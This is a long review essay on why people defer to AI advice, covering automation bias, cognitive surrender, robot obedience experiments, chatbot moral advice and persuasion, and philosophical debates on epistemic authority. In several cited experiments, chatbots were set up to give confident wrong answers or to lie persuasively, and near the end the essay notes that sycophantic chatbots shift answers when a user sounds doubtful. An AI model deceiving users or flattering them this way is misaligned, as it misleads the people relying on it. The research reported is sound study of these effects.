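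Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming surveyed 300 Americans for a 2024 paper, and 67% thought there was at least some possibility that ChatGPT had conscious experiences. In 2025, with Jonathan Birch, they tested whether such beliefs affect how people take advice. In that study, 410 people rated a language model's mental capacities and then made a series of decisions, which they could revise after seeing the model's advice. People who thought the model was intelligent followed its advice more, while those who credited it with feelings followed it, if anything, slightly less.

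### Awe and magic

Psychologists usually define awe as the response to something so vast that it exceeds a person's understanding of the world. In *Awe, Uncertainty, and Agency Detection* (2014), Piercarlo Valdesolo and Jesse Graham tested whether awe makes people believe in unseen agents. They showed some volunteers sweeping footage from the BBC series *Planet Earth*, and others something dull or funny. Those who watched the nature footage expressed more belief that God or some other supernatural force controls events. In two of the five studies, awe also made people more likely to think that a person had produced sequences that were in fact random. Valdesolo and Graham suggest that awe makes uncertainty harder to bear, and that believing somebody is in charge makes people feel less uncertain.

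This is the best experimental support for McArthur's step from awe to worship, but it doesn't show that people come to worship the thing that awes them. The volunteers came to believe a little more in God, not in the waterfall they had watched. Awe at a machine might likewise make people think of its creator, which could be a god or the company's engineers. It is also unclear how long the effect lasts, because the volunteers answered the questions soon after watching.

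Awe at AI is most common among people who know little about it. In seven studies reported in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) mostly found that the people who understood AI least were the keenest to use it. Most people they asked guessed the opposite, and all 36 executives they surveyed at a European insurance company said they would aim AI products at knowledgeable customers.

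One of these studies gave a representative sample of 1,006 Americans a 25-question quiz about AI. Participants then rated how much they agreed that AI seems magical, supernatural or like wizardry, and whether they would rather have a human or an AI do jobs such as inventing a recipe or a funny story. People who scored lower on the quiz found AI more magical and were more willing to give it the jobs. A typical difference in quiz scores corresponded to a difference of about half a point on the seven-point preference scale. Seeing AI as magical accounted for perhaps a tenth to a third of that half point.

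Another study of 1,000 people also measured awe, asking about goosebumps and the sense of witnessing "something grand". Lower scorers again reported more magic and more awe, and these feelings statistically explained their greater interest in AI products. But the difference in interest was only about a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale. Lower scorers also thought AI less capable and feared it more. Awe can mix attraction with dread, so their fear is compatible with their interest, but that interest did not come from a high opinion of AI's abilities.

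The kind of task matters too. Tully and colleagues gave each of 1,006 consumers one of two lists of tasks from the same ten fields. One list had tasks that seem to need human qualities, such as writing an opinionated editorial, and the other had tasks such as checking facts for a news outlet. Lower scorers preferred AI more than higher scorers did for the first list, and less for the second. AI seems magical when it does what people thought only a person could do, and checking facts rarely has that effect.

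The researchers measured people's knowledge of AI but didn't teach anyone about it, so their studies don't show whether a course on AI would make people less awed by it. *AI literacy is directly associated with positive attitudes*, a survey of trainee teachers, reports the opposite pattern, although people can like AI in general without wanting it to write their editorials. Nor were the students in Tully and colleagues' sample worshipping a chatbot if they would have let it write their essay on Archduke Franz Ferdinand. The studies do show that people who know less about AI tend to be more in awe of it, as Forster supposed.

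In E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops", educated people no longer understand the Machine because they have stopped trying to. Superhuman machines could be hard to understand even for people who study them closely. Knowing how a trick works makes it less impressive, but if a language model proved the Riemann hypothesis and nobody had read the whole proof, knowing in general how such models work wouldn't tell a mathematician why the argument succeeds. Experts may then feel awe too, though they would at least know what they had failed to understand.

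### Reminders of God

If awe connects machines with gods, thinking about God might change how people respond to a machine. In *Thinking about God increases acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making*, Karataş and Cutright (2023) reported eight experiments with 2,462 people, in which participants with God in mind were more willing to consider AI recommendations on subjects from food to mutual funds. In one experiment the researchers asked people to write about what God meant to them, and in another they played religious or secular music in a dental clinic's waiting room (*Research Suggests Thinking About God Makes People More Likely to Trust AI*, Duke University's Fuqua School of Business).

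They argued that thinking about God makes people feel small, which reminds them that humans make mistakes, so a human adviser loses some of his advantage over AI. This explanation does not involve seeing AI as divine. They also tested whether AI benefits from being mysterious in the way that God is, and found no support for the idea. Cutright added that people's usual preference for a human adviser shrank until it was closer to even, but they did not come to prefer the AI.

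The finding has not held up well. Moore, Schroeder and colleagues (2024), in *Does thinking about God increase acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making?*, closely repeated the five online experiments and found no effect. FORRT's *Thinking about God increases acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making*, an entry in an atlas of replications, gives correlations of 0.03, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.00 for four of the repeated experiments, the largest of which would account for less than a thousandth of the variation in people's answers.

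Karataş and Cutright's *Reply to Moore et al* (2024) proposes that the effect depends on whether participants really do the task meant to make them think of God, and on what they already thought of AI. That is possible, and Moore and colleagues did not repeat the other three experiments. The original paper also drew on data about the use of automated financial advisers by 53,563 people in 21 countries, but these data can't show that thinking about God caused anything.

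Two other results cast further doubt on the idea that thinking about God makes people favor AI. *How Thinking About God Transforms Self Recognition and AI Preferences* reports two studies in Japan, of 168 and 120 people, in which writing about God made participants feel smaller. It did not make them think worse of humans or better of AI, so the proposed explanation failed at its second step. *Do Religious Primes Increase Risk Taking?* reports that two replications with 1,104 participants failed to support an earlier claim that reminders of God make people take more risks. It seems safest to assume that a passing thought of God does little or nothing to raise people's opinion of a machine.

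Surveys of lasting religious belief give mixed results. *God or the Machine?* (2026) found that people who were more religious had more negative attitudes to AI, both among 1,021 Chileans and among 411 religious Americans. *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask* (Zheng, Law and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 695 Americans and found that those who prayed and attended services more often also asked chatbots for moral advice more often, with correlations of 0.31 and 0.33 in two samples. Both findings can be true, because someone may dislike AI's effect on society and still ask it for moral advice.

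In Zheng and colleagues' data, most of the link between being religious and asking chatbots for moral advice came from religious people asking for moral advice more often in general, including from friends and family. A smaller part came from seeing chatbots as trusted moral authorities, though in the second sample religious people were no longer clearly more likely to see them that way after the researchers adjusted for age, education, income and politics. The second survey also measured how human chatbots seemed to people and how much people respected authority in general, but neither explained anything further once the model included the other factors.

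Machines may also compete with God for people's belief. *Exposure to automation explains religious declines* describes an experiment in which 1,400 people read about three recent advances, either in AI or in other sciences. Reading about AI lowered religious conviction. This doesn't show that people transferred their faith to machines, since they can lose some of a belief without replacing it.

### Reasoning on display

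Many chatbots now show some working before they answer. The model first generates a "chain of thought", intermediate text that it uses to produce the answer, and this often makes the answer more accurate. Users may see only a summary by a smaller model, or a label such as "reflecting" or "planning". Even the full text doesn't always match the process that led to the answer.

Lack and colleagues argue that this display encourages deference in two ways. A program that appears to consider an assumption and then revise it seems to think like a person, and so seems able to take over a person's judgement. A tidy series of steps also resembles an expert's justification, which strengthens the belief that the machine knows better. They consider this belief the real cause of deference. People have also long seen machines as precise and objective, so chatbots can seem to combine a computer's accuracy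 with a person's understanding. In one study that Lack and colleagues cite, some clinicians who saw an AI explanation that contradicted known medical facts concluded that "the model must know something I don't".

Lack and colleagues ran no experiment to test this argument, and they say that displayed reasoning does not necessarily increase deference. But the distinction between seeing a mind and seeing a superior fits the evidence from other studies. In Colombatto and co-authors' experiment, people followed a model's advice when they thought it was intelligent, whatever they thought about its feelings. In Zheng and colleagues' second survey, perceived authority predicted how often people consulted a chatbot, and perceived humanness did not improve the prediction.

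Tully and colleagues' results fit less well, because the people keenest on AI thought it less capable than others did. Perhaps wanting to use a machine and deferring to it have different causes. Lack and colleagues go too far when they call anthropomorphism the "required frame" for deference on complex tasks. Drivers follow a satnav's wrong directions without imagining that it thinks, and some people may trust a machine because it seems unlike a person, with no moods and nothing to gain.

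Showing the working can also help the user. If Anna asks about her son's medicine and the chatbot's steps use the wrong body weight, she can catch a mistake that she could not have caught from the answer alone. When she asks about her marriage, the steps may look just as orderly, but they contain no figure she can check.

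## Do people trust machine answers too much, and do they obey machine orders?

In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested whether people catch a machine's mistakes. They put students at a simple flight simulator and gave some of them a computer aid that pointed out which gauges needed attention. The aid was very reliable but not perfect. Students with the aid noticed 59% of the problems it did not flag, while students without it noticed 97% of the same problems. When the aid recommended something that the gauges contradicted, about two-thirds of the students followed the recommendation, although they knew that the gauges were always right.

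Psychologists call this automation bias, the habit of relying on an automated aid instead of watching and checking for oneself. The students had several tasks to juggle, and ignoring a gauge that a good aid is already monitoring saves effort nearly every time, so the habit isn't simply laziness. The crew of the *Royal Majesty* had probably come to rely on their navigation system for the same reason.

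By the 2010s other psychologists were worried that people trusted machines too little. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey asked people to predict such things as how well business students had done on their course. Participants then chose whether their bonus would depend on a human's forecasts, often their own, or on a statistical model's. People who had seen how the model performed were less likely to choose it than people who hadn't, even when they had seen it outperform the human. They had also seen it make mistakes, which they seemed to forgive less easily than a person's.

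Four years later Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore published *Algorithm Appreciation*. Their participants made a guess, such as a stranger's weight from a photograph, then received advice and guessed again. They moved their guesses closer to the advice when the researchers said it came from an algorithm than when the researchers said the same advice came from other people.

The findings conflict less than the papers' titles do. Logg's participants never learned how accurate the advice was, whereas Dietvorst's turned against the model after seeing it make mistakes. Dietvorst's participants were also often giving up their own forecasts, while Logg's were responding to an outside source in either case. Logg's participants preferred the algorithm less strongly when the alternative was their own estimate. Professional forecasters discounted the algorithm's advice and were less accurate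 as a result. People seem to start by trusting machines a good deal, especially on subjects they don't think they know well, and to lose that trust when they see the machine fail.

A staged fire at the Georgia Institute of Technology doesn't fit this pattern. In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2016), Paul Robinette and co-authors had a robot guide 26 volunteers, one at a time, to a meeting room. For half of them, the robot went into the wrong room first. The researchers then filled the corridor with artificial smoke and set off the alarm, and the robot pointed towards a doorway the volunteers had not used before. All 26 followed it, including those who had just seen it go into the wrong room.

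In a small follow-up, the robot pointed into a dark room with no visible exit, and most people still didn't leave the way they had come in. Science in Poland's *People will do harm when a robot tells them to* describes most of them as following the robot's suggestion, but some only stood beside it and waited. Perhaps the smoke left people no time to think about the robot's record. They may also have guessed that a university would not put them in danger, in which case the experiment is a poor guide to how people behave in a real fire.

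### Following a chatbot's wrong answers

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) call it "cognitive surrender" when people adopt an AI's answer as their own with barely any scrutiny. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which a person hands over one defined piece of a task and stays in charge of the rest. Anna is offloading when she uses the chatbot as a calculator, but she surrenders if she also lets it decide whether her son needs the medicine at all, without thinking about it herself.

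Shaw and Nave tested people on seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. In the first experiment, 359 people worked on the puzzles in a laboratory, and about two-thirds of them had a version of ChatGPT on the screen that they could consult or ignore. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short, confident justification.

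People without the chatbot solved 46% of the puzzles. People with it solved 71% when it was right and 32% when it was wrong. Those who consulted it followed its correct answers 93% of the time and its wrong answers 80% of the time. Having the chatbot also raised people's average confidence from 65% to 77%, although about half of its answers were wrong.

The 80% figure overstates the harm because it counts only the cases in which people opened the chat, which they did for about half the puzzles. Across all the puzzles on which the chatbot was wrong, people consulted it and took its answer about 42% of the time, and some of them would have given the tempting answer anyway. The drop from 46% to 32% is a better measure of the harm, and it is still large given that using the chatbot was optional.

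A second experiment gave some people only 30 seconds per puzzle. They solved fewer, but were no more inclined to follow wrong advice. A third paid people 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and told them immediately whether they were right. This made them reject wrong advice 42% of the time instead of 20%, so they still followed it more often than not. People who trusted AI more were generally more likely to follow it when it was wrong. Shaw told PsyPost, for its article *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, that the experiments demonstrated the phenomenon cleanly but did not show how people use AI in ordinary life.

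The third experiment combined money with feedback, so it can't show which of them helped. Another set of experiments tested money by itself. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the Italian cartoon *Momo*. Text on the internet rarely mentions such details, and the language model in the study nearly always got them wrong. Participants could always decline to answer.

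In the first experiment, people without AI declined 36% of the time, compared with 6% for people who could consult it. In a later experiment, access to AI raised average confidence from 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale, while the share of correct answers fell from 28% to 10%.

The researchers then offered 10 cents for a correct answer, took away 10 cents for a wrong one and reminded people of this before every question. People with AI now said "I don't know" 8% of the time, up from 2%, but people without it said so 41% of the time with the same incentives. The money also made people consult the AI slightly less and raised their accuracy from 11% to 16%. In the last experiment, the advice appeared on the screen without people asking for it, and it reduced "I don't know" answers just as much.

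The participants couldn't have known that the researchers had picked questions the AI would get wrong. Someone who can't remember a cartoon turtle, and who has seen chatbots answer all sorts of questions correctly, has some reason to accept the AI's answer. When the researchers tried a few of the questions on stronger models, those models got most of them right. The participants still relied on the AI too much, because they could have done better. They could decline without penalty, and people without AI gave nearly three times as many correct answers.

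Feedback seems to matter more than money. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had students answer 30 two-option questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, and then discuss five of them with a chatbot. The researchers told the chatbot which answer to argue for. In an experiment with 420 students, the advice on the first four questions discussed was always right for some students and always wrong for others. On the last question, which the student had answered correctly and with great confidence, the advice was always wrong.

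Some students discussed the questions with the chatbot and learned the correct answer after each one. On the last question, 67% of them gave in if the chatbot's earlier advice had always been right, and 21% if it had always been wrong. Among those who discussed the questions but never learned the correct answers, 38% gave in after right advice and 48% after wrong advice, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

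Trust was high from the first conversation, although the researchers had expected it to build gradually. It fell when feedback exposed mistakes, which is broadly consistent with older work on algorithms. In an earlier experiment without feedback, students kept following a chatbot that was always wrong, even though they rated it as less accurate than one that was always right.

In their last experiment, Jones and colleagues had some people take advice from the model GPT-5 and others from another participant. People ended up agreeing with the AI 83% of the time and with the human 65% of the time. They weren't told which kind of adviser they had, but 94% of those with the AI guessed correctly. The human advisers were members of the public with no special knowledge, and their messages were about a quarter as long as the AI's, so the result doesn't show that people would prefer a chatbot's advice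 to an expert's.

In all these conversations the model was also told to be as persuasive as possible and allowed to lie. Ordinary chatbots are wrong less often and usually aren't set up to mislead. But people noticed little without feedback, and this applies to ordinary life too, because they seldom get feedback or look for it. Lack and colleagues cite a finding that fewer than 1% of people who see one of Google's AI summaries click a link to check it against its source.

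### Scoring trust against accuracy

How often people agree with a machine is not enough to measure calibration, because someone who accepts all its advice without checking agrees as often as someone who checks all of it and finds it right. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of the methods, quotes a stricter standard, under which people must be able to tell correct advice from incorrect and act on the difference.

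The usual test is to have people answer once before they see the machine's advice and again afterwards. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) gives two formulas that Max Schemmer and co-authors published in 2023:

- **Relative AI reliance** is the share of cases in which a person switches to the machine's answer, out of all those in which the person was wrong at first and the machine was right.
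- **Relative self-reliance** is the share of cases in which a person keeps their own answer, out of all those in which the person was right at first and the machine was wrong.

*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) explains that a perfectly calibrated person would score 1 on both. In an invented example, a trainee radiologist reads 200 scans, writes down a diagnosis for each and then sees the machine's diagnosis.

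| First diagnoses | Scans | Trainee's final diagnosis is right |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 110 | 110 |
| Trainee wrong, machine right | 60 | 54 |
| Trainee right, machine wrong | 20 | 5 |
| Both wrong | 10 | 0 |
| Total | 200 | 169 |

Her relative AI reliance is 54 out of 60, or 0.90, so she usually accepts the machine's correct diagnosis when her own is wrong. Her relative self-reliance is 5 out of 20, or 0.25, so she also usually gives up a correct diagnosis when the machine's is wrong. Her supervisor might not notice this, because she gets 169 scans right with the machine and would have got only 130 right alone. But the machine alone would have got 170, and she would have got 184 if she had kept her diagnosis in all 20 cases where she was right and it was wrong.

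Resisting wrong advice gets harder to practise as machines improve. At present the trainee and the machine disagree on 80 scans, and she is right on a quarter of them. Suppose a better machine makes only two mistakes in 200 scans and she reads one of those two correctly. They would then disagree on about 70 scans, and she would be right on one. Deferring to the machine when they disagree would almost always be right, and she would have to read about 4,000 scans to meet 20 cases where she should resist. Researchers would need as many scans to measure whether she could.

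She may also lose the skill that made her right. Shaw and Nave cite a 2025 study of Polish clinics by Budzyń and co-authors. Before the clinics introduced AI, doctors found precancerous growths in 28% of colonoscopies. Afterwards, they found them in 22% of the colonoscopies they did without AI. The patients may have differed between the two periods, so AI may not explain the whole drop. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) links students' use of generative AI on maths problems to quicker work and poorer retention. It says calculators and spreadsheets did not cause such a decline.

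Explanations may only partly help people judge machine advice. *Explain To Decide* (2023), a review, describes a study in which explanations affected how readily people switched to correct advice but had no significant effect on how well they resisted wrong advice. Jones and colleagues' experiment with 420 students gives a rough measure of this resistance. On the last question, every student began with the right answer and the chatbot was always wrong. Students who talked to it kept their answer 58% of the time.

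### Orders from a robot

Giving in to a machine is more serious when somebody else could get hurt. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* reports a simulation in which 135 students saw brief flashes of greyscale drone pictures and had to tell enemy fighters from civilians. A robot then gave its opinion, disagreeing with them at random. The students reversed their judgement in most cases where it disagreed, and their decisions about whom to kill got much worse. However, the pictures were hard to read, nobody was really going to die, and the robot only gave advice, which the students were free to ignore.

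Stanley Milgram's experiments at Yale in 1961 and 1962 are still the usual starting point for research on obedience to orders. He told volunteers they were helping with a study of memory. Each volunteer read out word pairs to a man in another room and gave him an electric shock for every mistake, starting at 15 volts and rising by 15 volts each time to 450. The shocks were fake and the man was an actor. If the volunteer hesitated, an experimenter told him to go on. In the best-known version, everyone went to at least 300 volts and 65% continued to 450, as Haslam and Reicher (2012) recount in *Contesting the "Nature" Of Conformity*.

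That version was not typical. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014; a different Haslam) pooled 21 versions with 740 participants, of whom 43.6% continued to the maximum shock. When volunteers chose the voltage themselves, 1 in 40 went that far, compared with 37 in 40 when somebody else pressed the switch. *Manufacturing Pessimism* argues from the archives that Milgram adjusted the procedure until it produced high obedience, then reported his results selectively.

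One version of the experiment comes fairly close to testing obedience to a machine. The experimenter explained the task and left the building, and the volunteer followed recorded instructions. Fifteen of 40 volunteers went to 450 volts, compared with 25 of 40 when the experimenter stayed in the room, so his presence apparently made people much more likely to obey.

Milgram thought people under authority come to see themselves as instruments of another person's will. Haslam and Reicher argue that his volunteers obeyed because they identified with the cause of science. The volunteers tended to continue when the experimenter said the experiment required it, and to refuse when he said they had no other choice. Many later said they were glad to have helped.

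Grzyb and Dolinski (2025) criticize this reading in *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner*. They point out that the order telling volunteers they had "no other choice" contradicted a promise that they could leave at any time, which might explain why it backfired. They also cite their own recent experiment, in which people obeyed just as much when they thought they were helping with commercial market research. Birney, Reicher and colleagues (2022), in *Engaged followership and toxic science*, tested the idea by telling people that a study served either neuroscience or social science. People persisted longer for neuroscience in two experiments, but not in a third. Identification probably explains only some of the obedience.

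Another explanation is that people obey because they dread confrontation. Grzyb and Dolinski describe an analysis by Künstler in which an average of 55% of participants obeyed to the end when stopping meant defying the experimenter to his face, compared with 11% when it didn't. Most people presumably mind being rude to a robot less than being rude to a professor, so if embarrassment matters that much, a robot should get less obedience.

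In *Obedience to robot. Humanoid robot as an experimenter in Milgram paradigm*, Grzyb, Maj and Doliński (2023) ran a version of Milgram's obedience experiment with a robot as the experimenter for 20 people and a professor for another 20. In each group, 18 people pressed every shock switch, according to Science in Poland. The groups were so small that a real difference of 15 percentage points could easily have gone undetected. For ethical reasons, the switches stopped at 150 volts, the point at which Milgram's actor first demanded to be let out, so the experiment ended where obeying would have become hardest.

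Duller tasks let researchers test more people without frightening them, and in these tasks people obey robots less than they obey humans. In *Comparing obedience and efficiency in tedious task performance*, Maj, Grzyb and colleagues (2025) found that 63% of participants obeyed a humanoid robot and 75% obeyed a person, and that people worked more slowly and less effectively for the robot. In Canada, Geiskkovitch and co-authors (2016) told people to rename thousands of computer files by hand, and 86% kept going for a human experimenter, compared with 46% for a small humanoid robot. When the instructions came from a computer server with flashing lights, 50% kept going, which suggests that the robot's humanlike body made little difference.

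A fair number of people will do unpleasant things when a machine tells them to, though usually fewer than would do them for a person. It is less clear that they were obeying the machine itself, because each robot was giving orders on behalf of researchers who had designed the study and were paying or supervising the participants. Similarly, a driver who stops at a red light is obeying the traffic laws rather than the light. The robots also had no claim to know better than the people they commanded, so the experiments are weak evidence of how people would respond to a machine that did.

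### Moral verdicts, and being persuaded

In *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (2023), Sebastian Krügel, Andreas Ostermaier and Matthias Uhl asked ChatGPT more than once whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. It sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against it. The researchers showed these answers to 767 Americans, who then judged a case in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone sacrifices one. People who had read the argument for the sacrifice found it more acceptable than people who had read the argument against it. Yet 80% said they would have judged the case the same way without the advice.

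The advice influenced participants about as much when the researchers attributed it to a "moral advisor" and didn't mention AI, so participants weren't giving it extra weight because it came from ChatGPT. The finding is worrying mainly because they didn't notice the influence. People who think they reached a judgment on their own have no reason to check whether the adviser would have said the opposite at another time.

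Newer models have a better reputation. *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (2025), by Danica Dillion and co-authors, compared GPT-4o's advice with that of "The Ethicist", the *New York Times* column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. Americans rated the model's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct. People who think a chatbot gives better moral advice than a philosopher have a reason to defer to it, though they may not follow the advice they rate highly.

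Neither study can separate deference from persuasion, because the advice came with reasons. People who weigh an argument and change their minds have been persuaded, even if the argument was bad. The most impressive results on AI's influence also concern persuasion. Hackenburg and co-authors reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026) that AI changed more minds than champion debaters did, and was almost three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to give real money. These results show how well AI can argue, but people can be won over by an argument without regarding whoever made it as a higher authority.

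In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (November 2026), Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla studied 3,160 people, some of whom used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, their opinions had moved by the equivalent of one percentage point. A single conversation in which the chatbot openly tried to persuade people moved opinions by 21 points. The small effect after eight weeks suggests that people don't simply absorb a chatbot's opinions. However, the subject may not have come up often, and people may hold their political views more firmly than their views on an unfamiliar question.

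Jones and colleagues separate deference from persuasion most clearly. In the experiment with 420 students, half had no conversation with the LLM assistant and saw only a line stating which answer it gave as correct. They were given no reasons, so anyone who switched was deferring. On the last question, 17% of them abandoned a correct answer that they had been very sure of, compared with about 3% expected by chance. Among students who talked with the chatbot, 42% did. This suggests that even confident people sometimes defer to a chatbot, but that more of its influence comes from conversation.

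Some of what looks like persuasion may still be deference. Suppose Anna asks again about her husband, and the chatbot gives her six reasons to leave, four of them based on research about divorce. She thinks all six over carefully and finds them convincing. But she hasn't read the research and probably never will, so she has taken most of the argument on the chatbot's word.

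## When is it reasonable to defer to something that knows more than you?

Anna has accepted much of what the chatbot told her without checking it, but if it knows the research on divorce better than she ever will, that may be sensible. The philosopher Nick Bostrom similarly argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that humanity should defer to a superintelligence's opinion whenever feasible. Such a machine would be far better than people at almost every kind of thinking, so it would be more likely than people to hold true beliefs on most subjects. The EA Forum's *Principle of epistemic deference* calls this a heuristic, a rule of thumb that can have exceptions.

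Bostrom introduced the principle in chapter 13, where he asks what goals people should give such a machine. People in earlier centuries were sure of moral beliefs that now look appalling, and he thought ours probably contain mistakes too. Building today's morality into a very powerful machine might make those mistakes permanent. He preferred to let the machine do much of the work of finding out which goals are worth having, so he was recommending deference about values as well as facts.

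### Letting an authority's view replace your own

Linda Zagzebski thinks that preemption, in which an authority's view replaces a person's own reasons, is often rational. *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics* (Zagzebski, 2014) gives two ways to justify it. A patient may treat her doctor as an authority if she conscientiously judges that she is more likely to reach the truth by believing what he believes than by working it out herself. She may also do so if she judges that a belief taken from him is more likely to survive her careful reflection than one she works out herself.

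The main argument for preemption, from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, is about track records. Suppose Anna is wrong about fevers more often than her doctor. If she made up her own mind first and then gave some weight to his opinion when they disagreed, she would sometimes adopt his view and be wrong as often as he is. In the other disagreements she would keep her own view and be wrong as often as before. She can match his record only by following him every time.

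Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, describes experiments that Zagzebski uses to support this argument. The task is to predict whether the next flash of a light will be green or red, and 75% of the flashes are green. Rats always choose green, so they are right 75% of the time. People choose green about 75% of the time, apparently hoping to predict the red flashes as well, and so they are right only 62.5% of the time.

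Zagzebski thinks people can defer to others without losing their independence. A person who governs herself well will notice that others do better on some subjects, and will rely on them to reach her own ends. The philosopher Thomas Grundmann adds in *Facing Epistemic Authorities* that the opposite ideal, in which everybody thinks critically about everything, helps conspiracy theories spread and undermines trust in experts.

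### Mad and corrupt authorities

Jennifer Lackey objects that people who follow Zagzebski's advice cannot tell when an authority is wrong. She imagines a churchgoer who treats her pastor as an authority on morals. He tells her that women are morally inferior to men. The churchgoer has a great deal of evidence against this, but his word has replaced all of it, so she has no reason left to think the claim is false.

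Zagzebski's second test adds to the problem because a cult passes it easily. Members of a cult reflect on its teachings using beliefs that the cult gave them, and the more closed the group is, the better its teachings will hold up to that reflection. Lackey also points out that people who rely on an authority have little reason to collect evidence or listen to opponents. If they later lose faith in the authority, they have little else to base their beliefs on.

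She would rather treat experts as advisers. Jurors hear expert witnesses from both sides and weigh what they say, and nobody tells them to let one witness decide for them. She also thinks the track-record argument proves too little, because someone who followed an authority except when certain it was wrong would do even better than someone who followed it every time.

Zagzebski anticipated some of this. In her example, a doctor tells a patient to take 4,000 pills an hour for the rest of her life. The patient is more confident that nobody should take that many pills than that the doctor is a good guide to her health, so she can stop treating him as an authority. Lackey answers that comparing a doctor's advice with what one already knows is just weighing evidence, which preemption was supposed to replace. She adds that many followers never withdraw their trust, however outrageous the teaching.

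In *Preemptive Authority*, Grundmann defends preemption but agrees with Lackey that this reply fails. If a trustworthy colleague says that a red lamp is shining on some widgets, their red appearance is no longer evidence that they are red, and looking at them for longer won't help. Likewise, once an expert's view has replaced Anna's own reasons, she can't use those reasons to reject it.

Grundmann's solution is that an expert's judgment should replace a layperson's own reasons only within the expert's field. If a weather forecaster predicts that it will rain potatoes, a viewer should ignore her own ideas about meteorology, but she can still reason that potatoes grow underground, where the wind is unlikely to pick them up. If five friends share a bill of €242 and the best mathematician among them says that each owes €450, the others can object that a share can't be larger than the whole. A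 patient who is told to take 4,000 pills an hour can reason that she would have heard of it if doctors ever prescribed that many.

He also doubts that outrage is good evidence against an expert. In the Monty Hall puzzle, a contestant picks one of three doors, one of which hides a car. The host opens another door with no car behind it and offers the contestant the chance to switch. About 85% of people stay with their first choice because the odds look equal, but switching raises their chance of winning from one in three to two in three. Lackey's rule is to follow an authority except when certain that it is wrong, so the many people who are certain of the wrong answer here would reject an expert's correct one. A superhuman machine would presumably give many correct answers that seem wrong to people.

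Grundmann concedes that in a community cut off from outside information, the patient might have no reason to refuse the pills, and the congregation should believe the pastor. He accepts this because a rational belief can still be false. But one would expect a mad or corrupt authority to last longest in closed communities, so his defence is weakest where people most need it. Lackey's later paper *Preemption and the Problem of the Predatory Expert* adds an objection about experts who prey on those who trust them.

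Chatbots could put people in a mild version of that closed community. Anna can check her doctor's advice against other doctors, a leaflet or her neighbour. But if she checks a chatbot's advice by asking it what doctors think, and her neighbour has asked it too, most of her evidence comes from the chatbot itself. Asking another company's chatbot would help somewhat, but companies train their models on much the same writing, so the models may share mistakes. Lange adds that machines lack the hesitation and self-doubt that can reveal when a human expert has gone beyond what he knows.

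### Whether a machine can be an authority

Lange and the philosopher Rico Hauswald both think a source can be an authority without having beliefs. *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, a 2026 thesis, groups Hauswald with writers who revise ideas such as testimony to fit machines that probably don't intend to communicate anything.

Other philosophers think deference requires more than accuracy. *Experts or Authorities?* (Ferrario, Facchini and Termine, 2024) argues that expertise requires understanding, which AI systems lack. It also argues that a person who has learned to use an AI system well can form a kind of joint thinker with it, and that this pair can be both an expert and an authority. *Epistemic authority and medical AI* (Kerasidou and Kerasidou, 2025) argues that doctors should treat medical AI as a tool, because it offers accurate correlations while medicine looks for causes.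 *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs* (Mizrahi, 2025) argues that language models can't be authorities because nobody can hold them accountable.

Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, reply to a similar critic that a machine can be a source of authority without being an expert. That seems right for the track-record argument, which needs only a better record. A thermometer judges temperature more reliably than a person does, without understanding heat. Understanding matters more when circumstances change. A system that has learned which patterns on a scan go with a disease may fail at a hospital where the same patterns have another cause. Accountability matters because it gives people a reason to expect honesty. A doctor can lose her licence for lying to patients. A chatbot has no licence, but its lies could damage its maker's reputation.

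Lange rejects preemption, even for machines that count as authorities. He worries that people will assume a very accurate system has already considered whatever they know, and so will say nothing when it hasn't. His rule is to defer by default, but to hold back in four situations:

- the question lies outside the field in which the system has proved reliable
- the system shows bias or keeps making the same errors
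- a comparably reliable person or machine disagrees
- the user has evidence that the system plausibly did not consider

His position is close to Grundmann's, which is that an expert's view replaces a layperson's reasons only if she has no cause to think that she holds relevant evidence the expert lacks, that the expert is relying on reasons from outside his field, or that the evidence allows more than one rational answer. Both philosophers would tell Anna to accept the machine's answer unless she has relevant information it lacks.

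They still differ about whether experts should keep weighing their own reasons the rest of the time. Lange thinks doing so will keep doctors skilled enough to catch a machine's errors. It might, but he also thinks few current systems meet his standards for authority, and as systems improve, a doctor's second look will change the decision less often. To keep doctors skilled, hospitals would probably have to make them practise without the machine.

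If Anna does have extra evidence, she may not need to weigh it herself. Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, says that treating an adviser as a "guru" means, roughly, believing what you expect the adviser would believe if they had your extra evidence too. One often has to guess what a human expert would believe, but Anna can type her evidence into the chatbot and ask again. However, a sycophantic chatbot may change its answer merely because she sounds unconvinced, and she may find it hard to tell whether her evidence or her tone changed it.

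### How much weight to give the machine

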